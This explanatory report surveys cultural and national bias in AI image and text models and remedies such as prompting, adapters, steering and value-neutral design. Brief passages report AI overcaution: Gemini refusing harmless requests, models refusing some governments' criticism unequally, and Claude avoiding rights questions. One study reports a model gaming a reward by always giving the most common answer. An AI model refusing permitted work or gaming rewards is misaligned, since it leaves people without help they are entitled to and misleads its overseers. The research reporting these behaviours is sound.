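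The United States scores 62, which is on the achievement side of the scale, while the pictures favour care, so these values are not simply American. Developers train generators to make appealing pictures, and a preference for cheerful, cooperative scenes could produce much of this pattern. The study is stronger evidence that the generators draw similar relationships across countries than that they express any one country's values.

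### Balancing the training pictures

An obvious remedy is to train on more pictures from neglected countries, but this would require large changes to existing collections. To raise Africa's share of pictures with a known location from 3.8% to 18%, roughly its share of the world's population, a developer would have to discard about four-fifths of the pictures from elsewhere or use each African picture five or six times. Discarding pictures wastes data, and repeating them gives African pictures more weight without making them more varied.

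New sources would avoid both problems. These include captions in other languages, as the Spanish ones show, and photographs taken by local people. Basu and colleagues suggest that more multilingual data could help, but they did not train a generator on it, so their study does not show how much it would improve the results or reduce picture quality.

### Rewriting prompts and guiding the drawing

Changing the prompt takes much less work than retraining the model, but it can replace one stereotype with another. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested three generators with requests for cars and sofas "for women", "for men" and for other groups defined by age or ethnicity, then added the words "avoiding stereotypical styles". The table shows how much the added words changed the differences between groups and the similarity of pictures within each group.

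| Generator | Difference between groups | Sameness within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

The added words reduced the differences between groups in all three generators. In GPT Image-1, this happened largely because the cars it drew for men and for women became nearly identical. The changes within groups were not statistically significant overall, and none of the groups were countries. But the same could happen with countries if a generator stopped drawing poor Nigerian houses by drawing the same well-kept house every time.

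Image generators don't always draw what users explicitly ask for. Dai and colleagues tested Qwen-Image on cases where a neutral prompt had produced the stereotype in all three pictures. The model followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. Most of these stereotypes concerned gender, race or occupation.

To reduce stereotyping from neutral prompts, the same team tested rewriting the prompts and shifting the numbers that represent them inside the generator. When the researchers specified which stereotype a prompt was likely to trigger, the best versions improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points. When the system had to find the stereotype in a database, the gain was at most 2.9 points. A remedy that works in a test may therefore help much less in a product, where nobody specifies the stereotype in advance.

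Basu and colleagues mention another method, by Askari Hemmat and colleagues, which uses the Vendi score to guide generation. At intervals while the generator removes noise, the method compares the emerging picture with earlier ones and pushes it to differ from them. A small set of real photographs keeps the variation realistic. The method doesn't require retraining, but it adds computation to every picture and needs suitable photographs for each place. It also needs access to the generator's internal workings, so outsiders can't apply it to a commercial system.

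### Gemini's historical pictures

The best-known failure of an attempt to correct bias in generated images happened in February 2024. Users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a German soldier in 1943, and some results showed a Black man and an Asian woman in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also drew America's founders as people of colour. Google soon stopped it from generating pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, gave two causes in a blog post. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly inappropriate. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not describe the mechanism in detail. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, told *The Washington Post* that Google might have been adding hidden terms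 for ethnic diversity to users' prompts.

Adding terms for variety to the prompt "a doctor" makes sense because the prompt doesn't specify the person's origin. Adding the same terms to "a German soldier in 1943" will produce a wrong image, because that prompt leaves far fewer possibilities. Showing users the rewritten prompt would let them see and correct such mistakes, though it would not prevent them. In August 2024, Google began allowing Gemini to draw people again, starting with paying users and a newer image model.

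## Reducing bias in text models with prompts, fine-tuning and steering

Users can change a text model's leanings only through the prompt. Developers can also train the model further, alter its internal activations while it runs, or train a new one on different text.

### Telling a model to be unbiased

In their study of historical disputes, Salnikov and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. For disputes between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 83% of the time with this sentence and 81% without it. Each model gave 42 answers about these disputes, so GPT-4o-mini's two results differ by one answer. Llama 4 Maverick changed most, calling the two views equally correct in 52% of cases with the sentence and 43% without it.

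Telling the models to take sides was much more effective than telling them to be unbiased. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose the Chinese view at least 93% of the time. Models can adopt a perspective on request, but "unbiased" doesn't specify one, so a model that treats the American account as neutral can follow that instruction without changing its answer.

### Prompt language and cultural prompting

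Cultural prompting tells the model to answer as, or for, someone from a given country. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) compared this with changing the language of the prompt. Ten models gave 332,640 answers to 63 questions from the World Values Survey and a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to take a particular country's perspective.

Naming a country's perspective in the prompt and switching to the country's language both changed the models' answers, but naming the perspective brought them closer to those of the country's people. Doing both was no better than naming the perspective in English. The models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They answered most questions fairly neutrally but took progressive positions on some topics, such as social tolerance. The neutral answers could explain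 part of the lean towards those four countries, because they will look most like the answers of countries whose averages are near the middle of the scale.

Cultural prompting improved the match between later GPT models' answers and survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries in a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). For the other countries, it made no difference or made the match worse.

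### Local knowledge that models don't use

Cultural prompting can work only if the model has already learned something about the country. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models have often learned more than their answers suggest. GPT-4o answered orange when they asked it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered green when they asked about pumpkins in Japan.

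The researchers tested this with questions that had two possible answers, such as which of two names or cities was more likely in the user's country. Seven models answered the questions in English after the sentence "I live in [country]", and in that country's language without the sentence. Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher when the prompt named the country. The average gain was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B.

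This comparison changes both the language and the mention of the country, so a poor understanding of Bengali would be enough to produce a gap. However, adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, to the local-language prompts closed much of the gap. Weak language skills are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

Naming the country also made the models' writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues had them write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts and measured how similar the stories were. For Llama 3.1 70B, average similarity rose from 0.298 to 0.323 when the prompt named a country. GPT-4o's smaller rise, from 0.317 to 0.324, could be due to chance. A model judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical when the prompt named the country.

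### Training adapters for the worst-served groups

Fine-tuning changes the model's behavior through training, so users don't have to describe their culture in every prompt. The form that needs the least compute trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Czolgowski and Iyasele used adapters to better represent the people whom models represented worst. They defined 63 groups by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They asked each model 100 times per group how important God was in such a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then measured the distance between the model's answers and those of real survey respondents, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

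For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, the five worst-matched groups were all American. When answering as men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education level, Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real men answered 10. The researchers trained an adapter on 1,180 examples of these groups' most common answers to other survey questions, none about religion. Training took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the distances before and after training, calculated from the published figures.

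| Groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five American groups used in training | 0.342 | 0.284 |
| Other American groups (12) | 0.266 | 0.274 |
| Slovak groups (23) | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| Chinese groups (23) | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| All 63 groups | 0.232 | 0.245 |

The match improved by 17% for the five groups, even though the adapter's training data included no questions about religion. But the training mainly made Bielik give higher numbers for everyone. This improved the answers for Slovaks, whose average of 6.4 is close to the American average of 6.7, but made the answers for Chinese people, whose average is 2.8, much worse. Before training, the five worst-matched groups were all American, and afterwards they were all older Chinese people.

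A test of overall accuracy would have missed this, because gains and losses partly cancelled out. The average change for the 58 groups outside the training data was not statistically significant.

The same procedure backfired with Qwen3 4B, a smaller Chinese model. Its five worst-matched groups were all Chinese men, and training on their answers made the match worse for four of the five, while the match for American groups improved by 13.5%. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model was too small, but it also had fewer training examples and started further from the right answers. Both results come from one survey question, so they are better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they do. An adapter trained on examples from all three countries might avoid a uniform shift, but the researchers did not test one.

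### How fine-tuning makes populations look too uniform

Training on a group's most common answers teaches a model that everyone in the group agrees. Training on individual people's answers can have a similar effect, as Ziaei found with the Tulu 3 models, which are built on Llama 3.1 70B. Each model received a description of about 60 words for each of many real World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries, and predicted their answers to six questions. For every country and question, Ziaei calculated

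spread kept = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A score of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and 0 means it gives everyone the same answer. The last row of the table shows the preference-trained version after further training on answers to 15 other survey questions.

| Version | Correct predictions (%) | Spread kept, all countries | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
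|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| After survey fine-tuning | 57.9 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model's answers varied more than people's, so some of the variation that disappeared was probably noise. But supervised fine-tuning also created a gap between countries that was absent from the base model, and survey fine-tuning widened it. After survey fine-tuning, the model kept 87% of the spread among British respondents and 11% of the spread among Nigerians.

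Survey training did raise accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Giving each question's most common answer overall would score 52.6%, and giving its most common answer in each country would score 63.2%. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning each country's most common answers. The training also brought the overall distributions of answers closer to people's than after preference training, though the base model's were still slightly closer.

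Differences between countries can disappear along with differences within them. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the survey-trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. "Never" is the most common answer worldwide, but Kenyans' average was 3.4 on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10. Developers may well want a chatbot to answer "never" when a user asks for moral advice, but the same answer is a fault in a model that is supposed to report what Kenyans think.

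A model that makes one best guess per person inevitably loses some variation, because two people with the same description can disagree. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would keep about 31% of the variation on average. The survey-trained model kept less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya.

Ziaei tried several ways to restore the variation:

- **More random output.** Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of answers and left the spread almost the same.
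- **Reinforcement learning.** In a smaller Qwen model, rewarding correct predictions had little effect. Rewarding answers according to how common they were among real respondents cut the spread kept from 0.70 to 0.21, because the model earned most by always giving the most common answer.
- **Mixing two models.** Sending 5% of the questions to a model without survey training raised the spread kept from 0.51 to 0.62 overall, and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. The second model was much less accurate, so some of the added variation is probably error.
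- **Asking for percentages.** When GPT-4o first estimated how answers would be distributed and then drew one from that distribution, variation returned on the question about wife-beating, but accuracy fell by 12 points.

### Country adapters compared with people in four Asian countries

A model could predict survey answers badly and still give locally appropriate advice. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, therefore collected questionnaires and answers to everyday dilemmas from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They then trained 22 adapters for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each for one country and with one of six data sources, such as survey answers, conversations between AI agents playing members of a culture, or answers that human raters had scored highly.

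Telling a model to play a member of the culture improved the adapted models, general models (including GPT-5.6 Sol) and models built in the region, so cultural prompting was still useful with the adapters. Even with these prompts, the models' values were much further from those of the full group of participants than a random subset's values were. That is a demanding standard, since the full group includes the subset's own answers.

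The models also generally represented adults under 45 better than older people, and in Singapore they represented the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller ones such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture, they were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. An adapted model may therefore learn a country's perceived social norms rather than its people's own views.

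People's answers to an abstract values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete dilemma only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This casts doubt on the data that developers normally use for this kind of training, because a model trained on survey answers may learn little about the advice people would want.

Ratings of chatbot answers are also a weak guide to people's values. Yao and colleagues examined earlier conversations about values and controversial topics in which people had explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness. Preference training on ratings from Korea, for instance, could mostly teach a model what Koreans find helpful.

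### Finding and amplifying a country's features

Steering changes a model's activations while it writes, without retraining it. In the simplest version, which Veselovsky and colleagues used, researchers run many prompts with and without a mention of the country and record the activations at one layer of the model. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, which they add to the activations h when the model answers new prompts:

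h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A direction found with one task, such as choosing a likely name, also worked on others, such as choosing a likely city. Stories written with steering were less stereotypical than those from prompts that named the country, and as varied as those from prompts that did not.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, made the method easier to inspect by using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something people can recognise. One feature in Gemma 2 9B responded to olives and olive oil, and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Their method has four steps:

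1. Run 4,334 statements about the customs of 22 countries through the model and record how strongly each feature responds.
2. Keep the features that reveal most about which country a statement concerns.
3. Average these features for each country to get its profile, then subtract the average profile of the other countries.
4. Convert the difference back into the model's own activations and add it while the model writes.

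Here is the third step for Greece with three features and invented numbers.

| Feature | Greece | Average of other countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olive oil | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
| Islands | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| Tea | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Steering towards Greece would strongly amplify olive oil and islands but slightly suppress tea, even though the model also associates Greece with tea. Like stereotypes, the subtraction emphasises how a country differs from others.

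### What steering achieved

Khanuja and colleagues compared the features of a model's stories with the 22 profiles to see which country the model favours. When the prompt named no country, 33% of Gemma 2 9B's stories were closest to the United States and 27% to the United Kingdom. They summarised these shares with a bias concentration index, which is 0 when every country has an equal share and rises as a few countries take larger shares.

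The index was 0.333 when the prompt named no country and 0.115 when the researchers named each country in turn. With steering, it was about 0.05 whether or not the prompt named a country. In the most even condition, the United States still had 13% of the stories, about three times an equal share.

The index uses the same features that steering amplifies, so it was likely to fall even if readers would notice no difference. The index also depends on the list of countries, which counts England, Scotland and the United Kingdom separately but includes no countries in South America or sub-Saharan Africa.

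Better evidence comes from two model judges that compared pairs of stories. On how well the story reflected the culture, steering alone beat naming the country in 48% of comparisons and lost in 24%. On whether the story included less common cultural details, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering combined with naming the country beat naming the country alone in 55% of comparisons on the first measure and 59% on the second.

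Results varied by country. Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost three, but for Egypt it won only five and lost 11. Egypt's record improved to 13 wins and five losses when the prompt also named the country. The researchers don't know why some countries need both steering and the prompt.

These comparisons probably overstate steering's advantage over prompting. For each country, the researchers chose the weakest steering setting that kept the text fluent and scored higher than naming the country in the prompt, but they did not tune the prompt's wording. A judge that scores stories on signs of Thai culture may also give a higher score to a story crowded with them. Khanuja and colleagues warn that too much steering could produce caricatures.

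Steering is also limited by what the model has learned. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, converted the activations of three small models into lists of words while the models answered questions about different cultures. The models often mixed one culture's distinctive traits with those of a more dominant one, and seemed to have learned little about cultures with few online resources. Amplifying a country's features may bring out a dish the model rarely mentions, but it can't supply the Nigerian statistics that models failed to give in Afolabi and colleagues' tests.

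### Do locally built models express local values?

Building a model on local text is the most expensive remedy, and it doesn't reliably produce local values. Haslett and colleagues had already found that Chinese models answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele's question about God instead tests how well a model can answer as people from its home country would. Lower figures mean a closer match.

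| People imitated | Bielik 11B (Poland) | Gemma 3 12B (United States) | Qwen3 4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovaks | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| Americans | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model matched its home population best. Slovakia stands in for Poland, which was not in this round of the survey. Qwen's match with Chinese people was the worst in the table, because it usually rated God as important for them, while 52% of Chinese respondents gave the lowest possible rating. Qwen is by far the smallest of the three models, so its size may matter more than its origin.

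Some populations are easier to imitate than others, so comparing models within a row is more reliable than comparing countries within a column. Bielik was closer than Gemma to all three populations, but its advantage was largest for Slovakia, at 0.057, compared with 0.026 for China and 0.005 for the United States. This is weak evidence that a Central European model represents Central Europeans better.

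The models Yao and colleagues tested included two built in Japan, two in South Korea and one in Singapore. These models also came closer to local people's values when told to play a member of the culture, but they still did not match those values as well as a sample of real people did.

The values expressed in training text may matter more than the language it is written in. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on Japanese moral norms in English outperformed one trained on Western norms in Japanese. This suggests that translating American fine-tuning examples into Polish would not give a model Polish values.

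### Comparing gains, costs and the risk of stereotyping

The studies used different models and tests, so the gains in this table can't be ranked precisely.

| Remedy | Measured gain | Cost | Risk of stereotyping a nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an unbiased answer | Little or none | One sentence | Low |
| Changing the prompt language | Smaller than from naming the country | Translation | Low, but the model may still assume the wrong country |
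| Naming the country | Better match for 71–81% of countries in later GPT models | One sentence, if the country is known | Moderate: stories became more alike and more stereotypical |
| Adapter for the worst-served groups | 17% better for five groups in one model, but much worse for Chinese groups | Minutes of training, plus survey data | High if trained only on majority answers |
| Survey fine-tuning | About 8 points more accurate | About 100,000 survey answers | High: the model kept 11% of the spread among Nigerians |
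| Steering | Won 48% and lost 24% of comparisons with naming the country | Access to activations and a setting for each country | Moderate: less than naming the country in one study, but higher at high strength |
| Regional model | No consistent gain in matching local values | Training a whole model | Unclear |

For an ordinary chatbot, naming the country is the sensible first choice because it takes almost no effort and users can correct it if it is wrong. It works best for practical questions, such as which emergency number to call, where everyone in the country needs the same answer. Steering is more promising for stories and other creative work, where variety matters, but only developers and users of open models can apply it.

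None of these remedies yet makes a model a good substitute for surveying people. A company that wants to know how opinions on divorce vary among Nigerians would learn more from a small survey in Nigeria than from thousands of simulated Nigerians, because nearly all the simulated ones give the same answer.

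## Value-neutral design and its limits

Prompting, fine-tuning and steering all need a target, such as the survey answers of one country. Value-neutral design tries to avoid choosing a target by building a model that favours no contested set of values.

### The case for neutrality

A company that offers one chatbot worldwide serves people who disagree about divorce, religion and what children owe their parents. Nobody elected the company to settle these questions, and users can't vote it out if they dislike its answers. The New Yorker's *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (2026) describes the principles written for the chatbot Claude as marking a "striking transfer of public responsibility" to private firms.

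Neutrality relies less on the company's own authority than any other policy does. A supporter and an opponent of arranged marriage could both accept a model that explains the options and leaves the decision to the user, but only one of them would accept a model that took a side.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, accept much of this case but reject full neutrality. They point out that neutrality respects people's freedom to decide for themselves, and that the right view is often hard to know. They also cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. If so, telling users about a model's leanings doesn't fully protect them.

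Neutrality also has drawbacks. Giving equal space to unequal arguments can mislead people about the evidence, and many users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. American companies also have free speech rights, which may protect the opinions their chatbots express. These are good reasons not to demand neutrality in every answer, but companies still lack a mandate to promote their own views.

### Neutral procedure, aim and effect

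The philosopher John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), separated several things that people mean by neutrality. Rawls was writing about states, but the distinctions also apply to chatbots:

- **Neutral procedure** means that the method of reaching decisions relies on no moral values, or only on widely shared ones such as consistency. A developer might, for example, keep only the answers that raters on both sides of a dispute accept.
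- **Neutral aim** means that nobody designs the system to promote one view of how to live over another.
- **Neutral effect** means that the system doesn't make any such view more or less popular.

Rawls thought neutral effect was impossible, because any set of institutions helps some ways of life to survive. His own theory also had no neutral procedure, since it rests on substantive ideas about fairness. He defended a form of neutral aim instead. A chatbot that accurately explains divorce law to everyone who asks, without recommending anything, could have a neutral aim and still increase the number of divorces.

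### Can a technology be free of values?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether technology is value-neutral. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner argued that machines can favour some groups without anyone intending it. One example was a mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, that suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. In a 2014 essay on the slogan that guns don't kill people, Joseph Pitt argued that only people have values and that the objects they make contain none.

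Chatbots are a hard case for Pitt because their output includes recommendations. The values in advice such as "talk to your parents first" arguably belong to the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers, but the advice favours one side regardless of who is responsible for it. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that training text, post-training and institutional limits together put a model in "a position rather than a view from nowhere".

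### Testing the impossibility argument

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons why no AI system can fully achieve it, some much stronger than others.

Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, so a neutral model already conflicts with the views of people who reject them. This rules out a neutral procedure only in the strictest sense. A referee who favours playing by the rules can still be neutral between the teams. Fisher and colleagues accept that a more limited neutrality may be possible for people who share its underlying values.

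One objection to value-neutral design is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. The objection is a good one against a model that always recommends a compromise. It is weaker against a model that describes several views and recommends none, although such a model still has to decide which views to include.

Inaction can favour the stronger side. If a model refuses to discuss a border dispute, for example, the country that controls the territory keeps it. But this argument is about effects, and Rawls had already abandoned neutral effects as a goal. A refusal conflicts with a neutral aim only if the developer intends it to help one side. Refusing one side's requests more often than the other's is unequal treatment whatever the developer intends, and some models do this with requests to criticise governments.

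Neutrality can exist even if it is hard to check, and paired tests can find unequal treatment without any knowledge of a developer's intentions. Both points count against another premise, that nobody can verify neutrality because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the developer's intentions are hidden.

The technical argument that a model can't be value-neutral has two premises. The first is that training text and human raters are biased. This is a real obstacle and a reason to expect some bias to remain, but it doesn't prove that developers can never remove it. The second is that a model whose answers are neutral on average will sometimes give a one-sided one, but an occasional one-sided answer isn't systematic bias.

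The most serious problem is that people disagree about what is neutral. A list of pros and cons of arranged marriage may seem fair to a reader in London, while a reader in Lahore may object that it treats an ordinary custom as a controversy. No measurement can settle this, because they disagree about what baseline to measure bias against.

The argument therefore shows that no model would seem neutral to everyone on every question. It doesn't rule out a model that favours neither side of a particular dispute, by a standard both sides accept. Fisher and colleagues allow for this, since they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree.

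### Eight approximations applied to one question

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to single answers, three to a whole system and one to all the systems in use. The table applies them to an invented user who writes, "My parents have found someone for me to marry. We've met twice. Should I say yes?" The researchers rated each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (users' control over the information they get), and the last column lists the qualities they think it lacks.

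| Approximation | What would happen | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user agency |
| Avoidance | The model explains how arranged marriages work but gives no advice | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out the case for accepting, for refusing and for asking for more time | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model gives advice and adds that it reflects an individualist view of marriage | Safety, fairness |
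| Uniform neutrality | The model gives the same advice to users in Lahore and Stockholm | User agency |
| Reflective neutrality | The model gives advice that fits the user's own values | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer publishes tests of how the model leans on marriage | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | The user can consult several models with different views | Safety, clarity |

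These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Uniform neutrality lacks only one quality, but a model can achieve it and still be one-sided. The definition requires that, for any two sets of information K and L about the user or the topic,

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M(x | K) is the model's answer to question x given K. A model that tells every user to refuse an arranged marriage meets this condition perfectly. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that single answers can still be biased.

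Reasonable pluralism suits this question better because it shows the user more than one option and leaves the decision to them. However, Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague, which makes it hard to decide which views to include. Some people believe that parents may decide for their children. Including that view treats the user's consent as optional, but leaving it out means taking a position.

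Reflective neutrality requires information about the user's values, which may differ even within a family. If a daughter and her father disagree about a marriage, the same model could give each of them an answer that confirms their own view.

Diversity helps only if the models differ in their values. The Chinese and American models that Haslett and colleagues compared had similar moral leanings, so having developers in more countries has not been enough to produce a wide choice of values.

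### How four models handled political questions

Fisher and colleagues also tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek's R1 answer different kinds of political question. They first decided that the models should answer questions about voting and universal rights directly, refuse harmful questions, and give several viewpoints on matters of political opinion.

GPT-4o came closest to these targets. It gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of opinion questions and refused every harmful question. It also directly answered 88.6% of the voting questions and 64.6% of the questions about universal rights. Claude was more cautious, giving several viewpoints on 68.8% of the questions about rights and avoiding another 16.7%. Llama took a side without disclosing it on 8.1% of opinion questions, and R1 did so on 20.8%. Llama failed to refuse 30% of the harmful questions, compared with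 83% for R1.

GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, which may have raised its score. When two people checked a small sample, agreement was only 75%. The questions centred on the United States, and companies have since replaced all four models.

The test itself is not neutral about some values. Its questions about rights came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the researchers wanted the models to answer them directly, so they counted Claude's even-handedness as a fault. Any test of neutrality needs a list of questions on which a model should not be neutral. Few people would object to including slavery, but people in different countries would write different lists.

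### Matching each country's values

A developer could have the model express the values of each user's country instead of favouring no one's. This approach, which is reflective neutrality applied to nations, would stop one country's opinions from dominating, but people in the same country often disagree, as Wightman and colleagues' European data show.

Local values can also conflict with human rights. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) had five models answer World Values Survey questions. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional human rights documents. According to the paper, models less aligned with WEIRD values were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. For example, BLOOM, a multilingual open model, agreed that a man who cannot father children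 is not a real man.

The table's second column is a rank correlation showing how strongly a model's answers resembled those of Western countries in particular. The other columns show the percentage of answers that violated each document.

| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | South-East Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
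| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The 2% to 4% appears to be the gap, in percentage points, between GPT-4 and the two least Western models. Compared with GPT-3.5, the most Western model, Qwen has almost the same violation rate and BLOOM's is 1.7 points higher. Llama 3 is more Western than Qwen but has more violations under every document, and GPT-3.5 has the most under the South-East Asian one. GPT-4 may have done best because it was the most capable model. Judging by the percentages, each model appears to have given roughly 350 answers, so GPT-4 and BLOOM differ by only about 13 violations of the Universal Declaration.

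Some of the violations are factual claims rather than value judgements. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections". GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", which the judges counted as a violation of political rights, although that answer is true of some countries.

The study is therefore weak evidence that less Western models violate human rights more often. A better test would have one model answer as people from many countries and count the violations for each country. On single questions, though, matching a population's views can still conflict with human rights. A model that matched Kenyans' survey answers about wife-beating, for example, would sometimes excuse it.

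### Whether human rights are a neutral limit

A developer could make a model match local values except where they violate human rights. Critics reply that this limit isn't neutral either. In 1947, while the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association warned against basing it only on the values of Western Europe and America. The following year, 48 of the 58 member states voted for the declaration and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, which objected to the articles on marriage and on changing one's religion. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

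This history shows that the standard is contested, but not that it is purely Western. Delegates from China, Lebanon and India helped write the declaration. Zhou and colleagues also note that the regional documents share its core commitments to dignity and equality, though they differ in emphasis. The African charter, for instance, gives people duties to their families, such as respecting their parents.

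The Universal Declaration, the Arab charter and the South-East Asian declaration all require the free and full consent of both spouses. When asked about arranged marriage, a model could therefore insist on consent everywhere and let users decide how much weight to give their parents' wishes. Families who reject the need for consent would not consider this neutral, but the model would be applying a standard that governments in several regions have accepted, rather than one its developer invented.

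### OpenAI's Model Spec

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In the version presented in *sharing the latest model spec* in early 2025, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. According to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral*, that version stated that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", but still had ChatGPT call genocide and slavery wrong.

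The Spec also instructed models to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources fairly, "without imposing an editorial stance", as TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported. The Spec's sample answer to "Do Black lives matter?" was nevertheless a clear yes. Words like "significant" and "reliable" leave a lot to interpretation, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its rule about fulfilling requests from "any point on the opinion spectrum" could be read in many ways.

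In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised more transparency when it significantly changes its models' behaviour because of local laws, especially where this could affect human rights. This form of system transparency would let users in a country with strict speech laws know that a refusal reflects those laws, if OpenAI counts the change as significant.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganised the document around five values, which do not include neutrality: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes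 a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment".

Under these principles, a model could point out consequences that the user with the marriage proposal has overlooked, but should not make the decision for them. This limits the influence of the model's own opinions. It also treats marriage as the individual's decision, which a family that sees it as a joint decision would dispute.

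The revised Spec also makes following relevant social norms a default, but it is unclear which city's norms are relevant for a family that moved from Lahore to Leeds. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

### Claude's constitution

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a set of written principles, called a constitution, and Anthropic uses the results for further training. Because the principles are public, outsiders can examine them and object. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, argues that a constitution can entrench a culture's bias if its writers come from the culture that already dominates the training text.

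Pourdavood tested Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, on 55 World Values Survey questions whose answers differ widely between countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th of 89 countries (0.77) and Libya last (0.28). On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answer was outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time, while the highest national average was 9.0.

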